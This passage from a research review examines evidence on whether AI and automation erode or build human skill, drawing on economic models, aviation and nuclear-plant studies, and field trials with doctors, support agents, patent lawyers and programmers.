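| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

The same pattern held across the 303 occupations. In an MIT Sloan article, Thompson gives another example, taxi drivers, who used to need a detailed knowledge of local streets. Satellite navigation made this knowledge unnecessary, which led to lower wages and many more drivers.

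Autor and Thompson assume that each worker must do all the tasks that remain in the job. If an accounting firm could give the hard problems to a few specialists and the rest to anyone, removing the easy tasks wouldn't make every clerk's job harder. They mention that the number of accounting clerks may also have fallen because the remaining clerks became so productive that firms needed fewer of them.

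An accounting clerk who kept her job now spends more of her day on difficult problems, so she may well have become more skilled, as Zuboff hoped. The same change could make it harder for newcomers to learn the trade, if clerks used to learn it by doing basic bookkeeping. The data don't show whether either happened, because they cover pay, employment and job tasks, and nobody tested the clerks' skills.

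Even so, the illustration lacks this distinction, because h counts all work as equally good practice. A radiologist who hands over 30 per cent of her scans might lose far more skill if they are the ones that made her think than if they are the obvious ones.

### When everyone stops contributing

People also learn from what others have worked out, and this shared knowledge may shrink if everyone relies on AI. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, assume that a good decision needs two kinds of knowledge. An investor, for example, needs to know how shares and bonds work in general, as well as her own plans and how much risk she can bear. She learns both while studying her options, and some of the general knowledge she gains eventually benefits other people.

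AI that gives personal advice replaces the second kind of knowledge. The investor now has less reason to study, so she contributes less to what everyone knows. With less general knowledge, studying becomes less useful for the next person, who studies even less. Each person makes better decisions at first because the AI's advice is good, but the shared knowledge shrinks because nobody considers how their own studying helps others.

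Acemoglu and colleagues find that this can end in *knowledge collapse*, in which general knowledge disappears. Collapse can happen only if people cut their effort sharply when the reward for it falls. As the AI's advice gets more accurate, collapse becomes possible from a wider range of starting points, and beyond a certain accuracy it happens from any starting point. People can therefore be worse off in the long run with very accurate AI than with moderately accurate AI. Better ways of pooling what people learn, however, always help. If AI can generate some new knowledge without people, general knowledge falls to a low level but not to zero.

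A summary from the MIT Stone Center recommends a temporary moratorium on AI agents until shared knowledge recovers, followed by a permanent limit on how accurate their advice may be. Such drastic measures would be hard to justify without good evidence that collapse is likely, which the model itself doesn't provide.

Critics have focused on how people behave in the model. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) emphasises that collapse is unlikely if people keep making an effort out of curiosity, professional norms or obligation. For example, a scientist who enjoys her subject won't stop studying it because an AI could answer her questions. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in a given period of the model is identical and that generations never overlap. In reality, older people live alongside younger ones and can teach them, and Robbins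 argues that including this overlap would change the model's stability results.

The best-known evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. According to Catrinescu, it received more than 200,000 new questions a month at its peak in 2014, 3,862 in December 2025 and about 1,400 in July 2026. The decline began before chatbots arrived but accelerated afterwards. So people stop contributing when they can ask an AI instead. But the number of questions is a poor measure of knowledge, since many of the questions people no longer post may already have good answers on the site.

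### Which assumptions have evidence behind them

Of these models, only Autor and Thompson's comes with a systematic test of its main predictions against data. Catrinescu bases some numbers on field experiments and reports that the model matches the direction of a recent shortfall in jobs for young workers in occupations exposed to AI. The other models are theoretical, and their authors chose most of the numbers in them to show what could happen. Here is how the assumptions behind the main results compare with the evidence:

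| Assumption | Model that depends on it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People make less effort when AI helps more | *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, Acemoglu and colleagues | Some, from short trials in which people could get answers easily |
| AI use always lowers skill on balance | Caosun and Aral | False for Go players and for cover letters, plausible for copied mathematics answers |
| People learn most from an AI that sometimes fails | Singh and colleagues | None that they report |
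| People's own learning adds to shared knowledge | Acemoglu and colleagues | Indirect, from activity on public websites |
| Each worker does all the tasks left in a job | Autor and Thompson | Assumed, though changes in pay and employment fit the predictions |

Except for Autor and Thompson's, all of these models also depend on skill or knowledge declining when people stop contributing effort. Studies of some professions suggest that individual skill does decline, but the models' results also depend on how fast. In the illustration, a person who does half the work ends up with a skill of 0.47. If she forgot ten times more slowly, she would end up at 0.67, almost as good as someone who did everything herself. At that slower rate, doing only a tenth of the work would leave her at 0.48 instead of 0.13. An employer should therefore worry about AI use if workers forget at the faster rate, but might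 reasonably ignore it if they forget at the slower one.

Caosun and Aral can't directly observe how much of an AI tool's benefit depends on the user's skill, but they suggest looking at who uses it most. A tool used mostly by experienced people probably rewards expertise, while one used mostly by beginners is probably replacing judgement they haven't yet developed. Catrinescu cites a study of customer support in which AI raised productivity by 34 per cent for the least experienced staff, compared with 14 per cent on average. In Caosun and Aral's model, a tool like that puts beginners most at risk.

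They also propose a direct test of their theory. A firm would randomly vary how much its workers use AI, and test everyone without it at the start and every six months after that. To also test the co-improvement thesis, the firm would have to give some workers a better AI than others.

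## Pilots and plant operators: what happens to skill when the machine does the work

The models don't determine how fast people forget a skill once a machine takes over the work. The longest record of what happens comes from airline cockpits and industrial control rooms, where automatic systems have done much of the routine work for decades while people stay on duty in case something goes wrong. The co-improvement thesis requires skill to survive as machines do more of the work, and if it does, there should be evidence of it among pilots and plant operators.

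### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, gave reasons to expect the opposite. She wrote that designers may regard the operator of a plant as unreliable and try to automate the job away. The hardest work then falls to this same operator, who keeps the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate and often has to take over when the process behaves abnormally.

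Operators also lose the practice they need for those cases. When experienced operators move a process to a new level, such as a higher temperature, they make a few well-timed adjustments and it settles quickly. Beginners overshoot and overcorrect, so the process swings around the target. An operator who has spent years only watching may be a beginner again. If he takes over and the process starts to swing, he can't easily tell whether the cause is the fault or his own poor control. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, because people remember best what they use often.

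Even an operator who had forgotten nothing would need time to find out what the process was doing. People who ran plants by hand sometimes came in up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who takes over in an emergency has to act without that preparation.

Noticing the emergency is hard as well. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Plants therefore need alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

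An operator has what Bainbridge called "an impossible task" when a firm asks him to check a computer it installed because the computer controls the process better than he does. If the computer weighs more factors in less time than a person could, he can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators rarely have to step in. Singh and colleagues' model led to a similar conclusion four decades later. She also reported a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills. That would be never-skilling, in addition to the deskilling of the older operators.

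Bainbridge cited studies for some of these steps but did not test the argument as a whole. An operator who fails to rescue a plant may have forgotten how, lost track of what the plant was doing, or missed the alarm. Only forgetting is a loss of unaided skill, so each step needs its own evidence.

### What airline pilots forget

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 experiment that provides some of the clearest evidence of forgetting. The researchers trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them from flying altogether, and tested them four months later. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls if they had learned these skills well. But they had become significantly worse at mental tasks, such as recalling procedures, picturing the aircraft's position, calculating in their heads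 and recognising abnormal situations.

Airline pilots who use automation still fly, and they are supposed to monitor what the automatic systems do. To test whether this maintains their skills, Casner and colleagues put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a full simulator at NASA. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, nearly three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the route and guides the aircraft along it. Each flew into an airport that most of them had never visited, with a copilot who followed instructions but gave no advice.

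The 16 pilots flew by hand fairly well, although only two said they even sometimes practised with neither the autopilot nor the *flight director*, a display that shows which control movements to make. On the way to the airport, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in only 5 of 48 cases when they flew without either aid, compared with 1 of 48 on autopilot. Chance could explain that difference, but a real one would be easy to miss with so few pilots. They had more trouble abandoning a landing and climbing away. They missed the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases in one of the two hand-flown conditions and in 2 of 32 in the other.

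The pilots did worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer, using radio beacons and printed charts. All of them had trained in this method, but none still practised it:

| Navigation task | Pilots who made a serious error |
|---|---|
| Tuning in the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Flying to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Setting the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
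| Finding the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Flying the right heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the whole sequence without a serious error. Most could still operate the old equipment, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Four pilots read out an altitude from the chart and then failed to descend to it.

Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail after secretly switching off the system that normally warns of such failures. Nearly all the pilots noticed something was wrong, but many did not work out what in time. Twelve of the 16 followed a faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude, and five never visibly checked it against the other altimeters. When all the airspeed readings were wrong, 15 pilots flew on until the aircraft warned of a stall, and eight of them set off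 that warning at least four times.

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20 per cent of the time with the flight management computer on and 5 per cent of the time without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76).

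Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following the flight while the computer is flying, a form of substitute use, lose the ability to follow it without the computer. But less able or less careful pilots may both daydream more and make more errors, regardless of how automation affects their skills.

The study had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that still navigated by beacon, so by itself it can't show that anyone got worse. The 1971 experiment had earlier scores, but its pilots stopped flying altogether. Together they make it likely that the mental part of flying fades with disuse and that well-learned hand-flying lasts much longer.

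### Taking over from a machine that has failed

People can lose track of a task within minutes, long before they forget how to do it. Researchers call this being *out of the loop*. In an early experiment by the engineer Mica Endsley, people used an expert system, a program that recommends decisions, to help with a navigation task. After the system failed, those who understood the situation less well took longer to decide what to do. How much understanding people lost depended largely on how much control they had kept while the system was working.

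Endsley then compared finer divisions of labour. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) had 30 students clear coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes reached its centre, under ten arrangements ranging from fully manual to fully automated. In some trials, the automation cut out three times and the students had to work by hand for a minute. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) reports that students gained most when the computer carried out the actions, but only while it worked. When it failed, students who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well.

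Other experiments have mostly had similar results. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) summarises the same researchers' 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. A system with a higher degree of automation does more of the steps from gathering information to carrying out an action, or does them more completely. With more automation, people performed better in routine conditions but worse when the automation failed. The researchers call this the *lumberjack effect*, because the higher the tree, the harder it falls.

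Routine performance tended to be better with more automation, with an average rank correlation of 0.51 on a scale from −1 to 1. Performance after a failure tended to be worse, with an average correlation of −0.34. Only nine of the 18 experiments measured performance after a failure, and in five of those more automation made it worse. It fell most when the machine went from interpreting information to choosing what to do. The correlation for that step was −0.90, but this figure appears to come from only two experiments. Most participants in the 18 experiments were students doing unfamiliar tasks.

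A 1987 crash at Detroit airport shows how relying on a machine can end in disaster. According to Kaber and Endsley, the crew of a Northwest Airlines MD-80 tried to take off with the flaps and slats in the wrong position. These are movable parts of the wing that help an aircraft fly at low speed. An automatic system should have warned the crew, but it failed, and they had not checked the setting themselves. Only one person on board survived. Bainbridge had raised the problem of who notices a failed alarm four years earlier. But checking the flaps took no rare skill, so the crash is evidence about monitoring, not about forgetting how to fly. NASA slides also distinguish accidents in which the crew lost track of the situation from those in which skills had faded.

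Experts in a realistic setting may cope better than students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) had licensed nuclear power crews carry out realistic procedures in a full plant simulator. With more automation, the crews' situation awareness improved, and they handled failures no worse.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. A valve in the plant failed, but the computer system that guided the crews through their procedures kept working and could still help them deal with the valve. The measure of awareness covered which readings mattered most, but not their current values. There were also only eight crews in each condition, and the crews' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect. These are strong objections, especially the one about the valve, because a crew whose support system still works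 is not really taking over. In another nuclear experiment, Tao (2021) found good performance and a lower workload but less awareness of the situation when emergency procedures were highly automated. So the lumberjack effect is well supported for novices in simple tasks but remains uncertain for experts in complex ones.

These experiments are too short for anyone to forget a skill, so they don't test whether skill survives years of automation. But they show that someone who has lost none of their skill may still be a poor backup if they have not been following the work.

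### Fewer accidents and compulsory training

Airline accidents have become much rarer as automation has spread through the cockpit. Better engines, radar and air traffic control also contributed, so the trend doesn't show how much of the improvement is due to automation. But any loss of skill among pilots has not been enough to make flying more dangerous overall.

An invented example shows how automation can make flying safer even as pilots lose skill. Suppose pilots without automation face ten emergencies in every million flights, handle nine of them and crash in one. Automation then prevents nine of the ten emergencies, but the pilots' skill falls so far that they handle only 60 per cent of those that remain. On average there are now 0.4 crashes per million flights. Even if the pilots failed every time, there would be one crash per million flights, the same as before. An airline that wants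 the fewest crashes should therefore keep the automation and try to restore the pilots' skill.

Flight safety still depends partly on pilots' manual skill. IATA's *Flight Path Management Recommendations* (2026), from the airlines' trade association, counts 270 fatal accidents between 2005 and 2025 and attributes 63 of them, or 23 per cent, to errors with manual handling or the primary flight controls. Automation didn't necessarily cause these 63 accidents, because pilots made handling errors before autopilots existed. IATA also cites a safety alert in which the Federal Aviation Administration, the American aviation regulator, found that such errors were increasing.

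Regulators have responded mainly with training. In 2013 the FAA required airlines to emphasize manual handling more, train pilots in monitoring and in recovering from stalls and other loss of control, and give remedial training to those who need it. *New Guidance for Flight Path Management* (Werfelman, 2022) reports that the FAA drafted further guidance in 2022, which suggested more opportunities for manual flying. According to AVweb's *FAA Urges More Stick Time For Airline, Charter Pilots*, the FAA warned in the draft that pilots who fly mostly with automation may be less able to take over by hand when they suddenly need to. In 2026 IATA also recommended that airlines change their operating and training policies.

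Meanwhile, machines are taking over more of the flight. Pilots normally still fly the take-off by hand, but in October 2026 the FAA proposed conditions for approving what would be the first automated take-off system on a commercial passenger jet (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Proposes Criteria for Embraer E195-E2 Automated Takeoff System*).

Nuclear plants rely on training even more heavily. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the American regulator required plants to have simulators to test and regularly retrain operators, according to *Novices as models of expert operators*. At one American plant, operators reportedly spend four weeks on shift and one week in training, then have a week off. The American Nuclear Society (ANS) says in the foreword to its simulator standard that operators need such practice because plants now run without interruption from one refuelling to the next, which gives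 them fewer chances to gain experience. Bainbridge predicted that successful systems would have this effect.

Simulators avoid the loss of output that practice causes in Singh and colleagues' model, and pilots can practise an engine failure without putting passengers at risk. The airline still pays for the simulator and the pilots' time, but its competitors must pay too, because the law requires the training. That removes much of the problem Becker identified with general training.

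How well the training works depends on what it covers. Regular simulator sessions may partly explain why Casner and colleagues' pilots could still fly by hand. But pilots who said they had practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better when the instruments failed. The researchers suspect that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures, leaving pilots unprepared for others. Bainbridge had pointed out that unforeseen faults can't be simulated. She advised teaching general strategies for working out what is wrong, and letting operators run the plant by hand briefly in every shift.

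### From autopilots to AI that does cognitive work

Most jobs that AI now affects are more like navigating than handling the controls. A lawyer who uses AI to draft a contract still needs to keep track of how each clause affects the others. That is closer to the part of flying that the pilots found hard, so the fact that they still flew well by hand offers little reassurance about AI. The experiments on taking over are also relevant, because a programmer who has let an AI agent write code all afternoon may know the language perfectly and still not know how the program works.

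But unlike a pilot in flight, the programmer can usually stop and read the code. Bainbridge thought that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure, and much of the difficulty in the cockpit and the control room comes from having only seconds or minutes to act. Office workers who lose track of what the AI did can often recover by spending an hour on it, but only if they know that something is wrong and think it is worth the hour.

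An autopilot's failures also tend to show up sooner. Instruments will normally show within minutes that an aircraft has left its course, while a wrong legal citation may go unnoticed in a document for months. Some automatic systems hide a growing fault by compensating for it, so Bainbridge wanted them to fail obviously. She also proposed that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by a method and at a speed that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. AI systems that write fluent text whether or not it is true have neither safeguard. People may therefore accept wrong answers, as doctors sometimes do with faulty advice from decision software.

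Other professions can develop this problem more easily than they can adopt the remedy of regular practice. Pilots and nuclear operators need licences and have to pass regular tests, and one accident in their industries can kill hundreds of people, so regulators have strong reasons to insist on practice. Hardly anyone tests experienced accountants or programmers without their software. A firm could create an inexpensive simulator for such jobs by giving staff old cases with known answers and switching off the AI, but it would lose their working time and might see no benefit for years.

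Autopilots are also only a partial test of the co-improvement thesis. They can take practice away, but they don't explain why a pilot should have turned earlier, as a good AI tutor might. If AI teaches people while they work, it could make up for some of the lost practice, and people would then lose less skill than the aviation record suggests.

It may be too optimistic in another respect. Casner and colleagues stress that their findings on hand-flying apply to pilots who had first mastered it, and warn that the results may no longer hold if airlines reduce that training. All 16 of their pilots had considerable practice without an autopilot or flight director when they learned to fly. Students who use AI from the start of their training may never get equivalent practice without it.

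## Professionals after months or years of AI use

Some workplaces have now used modern AI long enough for researchers to check what its users can do without it. Studies of doctors, support agents, lawyers and programmers have found both losses and gains.

### Polish endoscopists after AI arrived

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the video.

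Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of this software in August 2025. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, they followed 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI. They counted only colonoscopies done without AI, 795 in the three months before it arrived and 648 in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. Chance alone would produce a difference that large less than one time in a hundred.

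Because this is a before-and-after study, the fall could have other causes. The review lists general trends over time, seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients. A change in the mix could have a large effect. According to a summary by the American College of Gastroenterology (2025), the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over as in younger ones, and 1.8 times as high in men as in women.

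Age and sex don't explain the fall in detection. The odds of finding an adenoma were 0.73 times what they had been before AI, and 0.69 times after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both. Some unrecorded difference between the patients could still explain the fall. Detection fell at all four centres, according to The Hospitalist, so a problem at a single hospital is an unlikely cause, but the size of the fall varied widely. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

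The study also doesn't show how much the loss mattered to patients. The doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per colonoscopy both before and after AI was introduced. They found cancer in six patients before and eight after. But they found only about 90 advanced adenomas in total, so a modest change in how many they missed would have been hard to detect.

If AI did cause the fall, it did so surprisingly fast. Experienced pilots could still fly by hand after years of automation, and experienced doctors seem unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the software to mark something, and searched less actively when it was off. That would be more a change of habit than a loss of knowledge, and it might be easier to reverse. Testing the same doctors again after a few months without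 AI would help show which it was.

A smaller study of beginners found the opposite. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared endoscopists who had used detection software during their first training with others who had trained conventionally. Those who had trained with AI did better on quality measures in their later, independent colonoscopies. But the study included only six endoscopists, so one or two talented people in the AI group could have produced the difference.

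### Support agents when the AI stopped working

*Generative AI at work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied customer-support agents at a software company. An assistant based on GPT-3 suggested replies during customer chats. The company introduced it to agents at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. The study covered about 5,000 agents, according to Brookings' *Borrowed expertise*, and the assistant helped novices most.

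Yao reports in a review of the research that during unplanned outages of the AI assistant, agents who had used it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. They seem to have retained some of what it had shown them.

The suggestions drew on data from the company's most productive agents, so a new agent repeatedly saw how a much better colleague might have answered. Reading them is more like the cover-letter experiment, in which people learned from a finished example, than like copying the answer to a fraction problem.

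Some of the improvement may have come from ordinary experience, since new agents usually get faster over their first months. Speed is also an incomplete measure of skill, because an agent can be quick and wrong. More importantly for the co-improvement thesis, the AI was weak by 2026 standards. It proposed text, and a person had to read it and decide whether to send it. An agent whose company now lets AI settle most chats without her would see far fewer good replies each day.

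Differences in the workers and their software may explain why the two studies' results seem to conflict. The endoscopists had a lot of skill to lose, and their software marked spots on a screen without explaining anything. The support agents who benefited most were new, and their software gave them complete answers they could reuse. Neither study assigned people to AI at random, and neither had a planned test at the end.

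### Patent lawyers after three months

In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) gave randomly chosen patent lawyers at 11 American law firms an AI drafting assistant for three months, then tested everyone in the trial without it.

A patent application describes an invention and makes *claims*, sentences that define what the patent protects. Patent lawyers use the term "patent profanity" for words, such as "must" and "essential", that can needlessly narrow that protection. Patent drafting suits a study of skill because learning to avoid such mistakes takes years of supervised practice, and other patent lawyers can grade the applications.

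*Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (Park, 2026), a detailed summary in Korean, describes the design. Of 133 lawyers, 90 got the assistant and 43 worked with their usual legal software. The assistant, which Google was developing under the name InFlow, could rewrite a selected sentence, insert new text, comment on a draft from an expert's or a reader's point of view, and look for inconsistencies. After about ten days and again after about 90, the lawyers drafted part of a patent application for an imaginary invention, and the AI group could use InFlow.

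For the unaided test, everyone received a draft full of deliberate errors, which an AI had written, and had to correct it without AI. Two lawyers from an outside firm graded each piece of work without knowing who had used the assistant. These are the differences between the groups, in standard deviations:

| Test | Who could use AI | Lawyers who finished (control, AI group) | Advantage of the AI group |
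|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting, day 10 | AI group | 35, 70 | 0.34 |
| Drafting, day 90 | AI group | 31, 67 | 0.38 |
| Correcting a draft, day 90 | Nobody | 29, 62 | 0.32 |

The last figure comes from a newsletter, The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026), and would put the average lawyer from the AI group at about the 63rd percentile of the control group. Over three months, AI did not reduce the lawyers' average skill at this task and probably increased it. Dropout alone is unlikely to explain the result, because about two thirds of each group finished.

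The effect differed by experience. Among senior lawyers, defined as those with at least seven years in practice, the AI group did 0.45 standard deviations better than the group without AI. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, although AI had improved their drafts more than the seniors'. Autor told Fortune that AI looks like "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*).

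Juniors who used AI showed no gain over juniors who had no AI, but the juniors without AI had also spent those three months practising law. If they learned something in that time, the juniors with AI learned about as much, and wrote better drafts during the trial. The trial shows that juniors did not share the extra gain that seniors apparently got, not that AI stopped them from learning.

Even that is uncertain, because only 24 juniors finished the unaided test, and only seven of those were in the control group. With groups of 7 and 17, chance typically moves the difference between the averages by about 0.45 standard deviations either way, which is as large as the seniors' whole gain. The trial was too small to rule out that the juniors gained as much as the seniors, or lost as much.

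Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* also reports that the juniors who used AI had more strong scores and more weak ones than those who didn't. The researchers suspect that AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. This fits the earlier evidence that people learn more when they use AI as a complement, but the comparison group had only seven people, far too few to support a claim about how the scores were spread.

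The senior lawyers may have improved because AI gave them more practice at correcting drafts. They already spent much of their time correcting other people's work, and they knew enough to see what was wrong. The unaided test measured exactly this skill. But the test draft was also written by AI, so after three months of reading AI text, the lawyers may only have learned its typical faults. That would still be useful, since overseeing AI requires a similar skill, but it is narrower than better legal judgement.

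The trial as planned would have answered more of these questions. *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), the plan registered as the trial began, allowed for up to 350 participants and had them correct drafts in both rounds of testing. In the actual trial, they corrected drafts only at the end. Without an early score, nobody can say how much any of the lawyers improved over the three months.

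Google also had a large stake in the trial. It made the assistant, ran and paid for the study, employs six of the seven authors and is a client of the law firms. The outside graders protect the scores against favouritism, but it would be good for another group to repeat the trial with more juniors.

A trial with 573 management consultants showed a pattern like that of the junior lawyers. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, gave some of the consultants ChatGPT for data-science tasks outside their training. These consultants did better on all three tasks than colleagues without it, but afterwards they showed no sign of being better at answering technical questions on their own. Someone who knows little about a subject can apparently produce good work in it with AI while learning hardly any of it.

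The seniors' gain may also depend on how much of the drafting is left to them. According to Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents*, current and former Google and Meta lawyers told a conference that in blind tests, experienced attorneys often prefer patents drafted by AI. Lawyers who correct AI drafts all day might keep getting better at it, but they may stop reading closely if they learn that the drafts rarely need correcting.

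### Competitive programmers over eight years

Three months is still a short part of a career. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, appeared in 2021 and ChatGPT in 2022, so the data cover years of work before and after these tools arrived.

Codeforces does not record who uses AI, so Yao inferred it. Programmers working without AI usually submit a solution, see it fail, fix it and try again, while those who get the code from an AI are more likely to pass on the first attempt. Yao combined three signs into an "AI-prompt signature": more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per solved problem, and fewer quick retries to fix bugs.

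He compared users who practised and competed only on Codeforces, where nobody checks for AI, with a smaller group who also appeared on the rosters of the International Collegiate Programming Contest or the International Olympiad in Informatics. Both competitions ban AI, supervise the finals in person and admit people only through qualifying rounds.

Among ordinary users, those with a stronger signature after ChatGPT's release improved less. An increase of one standard deviation in the signature was associated with gaining about 18 fewer rating points, or 6 per cent of the average gain. Among people on the rosters, the difference was smaller and could easily have been chance. In the collegiate contest, however, recent entrants whose practice had shifted most towards the signature were on teams that scored higher. Chance would produce a link that strong about one time in 18.

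Yao attributes the same signature to two kinds of AI use. In the open pool, many people let AI solve their practice problems and learned less. People who did that would have failed the qualifying rounds, so those who got through had mostly used AI in ways that helped them learn.

There are other explanations. A programmer who improves without AI will also pass more often at the first attempt, which could produce the higher contest scores. Good programmers also have less room to improve, so in the open pool they might combine a strong signature with slow progress. Yao's comparison over time counts somewhat against these explanations, because the gap between the two kinds of user is close to zero among people who joined before these AI tools existed and largest among the most recent entrants. However, if the signature measured AI use well, practice should have shifted neatly towards it at each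 release date, but it did not at either.

The ratings may also overstate skill, because Codeforces contests are unsupervised and someone who has AI solve practice problems can have it solve contest problems too. The true loss could therefore be larger than 18 points, but the measured loss is small. If AI were badly damaging the skills of most people who practise with it, we would expect their measured gain to be more than 6 per cent smaller, even with a rough measure.

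### Trainees who stop getting the work

The lawyers and programmers in these studies all had work to practise on, but trainees can also fail to learn because nobody gives them the work any more. The best-known case involves surgical robots, which aren't AI. In a 2019 study that Yao describes, Matt Beane examined what happened to surgeons' training when hospitals introduced the robots.

In a conventional operation, the surgeon often needs help, so the trainee holds, cuts and stitches, and takes on harder parts over time. With a robot, the expert surgeon controls the whole procedure from a console. The surgeon no longer needs the trainee's help, so letting a trainee take part is a favour that takes extra time. The approved ways of learning surgery stopped working, and some trainees worked out their own.

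This was never-skilling without deskilling. Because the experts kept operating, annual tests of a hospital's surgeons would have shown no decline until those experts began to retire. Unlike students who copy answers from a chatbot, the trainees did not avoid effort. They needed time at the controls, so telling them to think harder would not have helped.

AI can have the same effect in an office. A partner at a law firm used to give first drafts to a junior because she had no time to write them herself. If an AI writes a draft in a minute, she can correct it without involving the junior. Correcting it may even improve her own skill, as it seems to have done for the senior patent lawyers.

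### Fewer junior jobs

Some firms may go further and not hire juniors. The Signal cites a Stanford estimate, based on payroll records, of a 19 per cent employment gap for American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. It also reports that 1 per cent of 379 job advertisements in corporate training were for junior positions.

We can't conclude from either number that AI is the cause. The count of advertisements covers one field at one point in time, so we can't tell whether junior positions used to be more common. The payroll figure has a stronger basis, but hiring in the United States was slow in general. In July 2026 employers hired the equivalent of only 3.2 per cent of the workforce, and 1.9 per cent of workers quit. When few people leave their jobs, few jobs open up, which hurts people looking for their first job whether or not AI could do that job.

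If junior hiring stays low, expertise will take a long time to shrink. A law firm that stopped hiring today would keep gaining lawyers with seven years' experience for almost seven more years, as its current juniors reached that level. Its work might get better and cheaper in the meantime. Once senior lawyers became scarce, training a new one would take another seven years. *The AI Expertise Paradox*, in Issues in Science and Technology, makes a similar argument about chief clinicians, judges and senior scientists. It accepts that such people will still be needed when AI does the routine work, but raises the concern that people became good enough for those posts by doing that work.

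Everyone who works with AI could become more skilled while the profession as a whole loses skill because fewer people enter it. That loss would be a problem for the co-improvement thesis, and tests of individuals would not detect it. Going by the models of training discussed earlier, a single firm has little reason to prevent the loss if it expects to hire experienced people from elsewhere.

### Does skill at using AI grow with experience?

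People who lose some unaided skill might gain skill at using AI in return, but the patent trial provides little evidence that this skill grows with practice. The AI group's advantage in drafting hardly grew between the first test and the second, even though Google updated the assistant several times during the trial and switched its chat feature to a newer model. If the lawyers had become much better at using the assistant, the advantage should have grown more.

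The lawyers may have learned most of what there was to learn in the first ten days. But the second drafting task was harder, and a moderate improvement would be difficult to detect with about a hundred lawyers. Agents in the support centre did come to follow the assistant's suggestions more often once they had learned from experience that these were useful, and those who followed them more were more productive. Learning to follow suggestions is a modest skill, and it helps only while the suggestions are good.

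A bigger difference comes from what people know about the work. The guide *Who the Agent Rewards* summarises a study that Anthropic published in June 2026 of about 235,000 people who used AI agents for coding. The study rated users' expertise in each session by how they approached the task, so an experienced engineer could count as a novice in an unfamiliar language. Novices reached a verified success in 15 per cent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for users rated intermediate or above.

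Most of the gain comes from going from very little knowledge to a reasonable amount, and further expertise seems to add only a few points. The comparison is observational, and experts probably gave the agents different tasks than novices did. But if the pattern is real, people who let their unaided skill decline would also get less out of the AI, and the loss would be largest if they fell back to novice level.

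According to the guide, who benefits from AI depends largely on the type of tool. The support assistant recommended replies that a person could accept or reject, and it helped novices most. A coding agent takes actions that a person has to specify beforehand and check afterwards, and it helps people who already know the subject. Workplace AI is moving from the first type to the second, which may be why older studies often found AI narrowing the gap between strong and weak workers and newer ones find AI widening it.

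Choosing how to use AI is a skill too, and the best choice seems to depend on the user. In advertising research that Yao reviews, experts wrote worse ads when a language model produced the copy for them, while non-experts wrote better ones when the model commented on their drafts. In another study, which covered 1.8 million prompts, users who were shown what each request cost stopped letting the model search for a solution and began guiding it with detailed instructions, which they evidently already knew how to write but had not bothered to.

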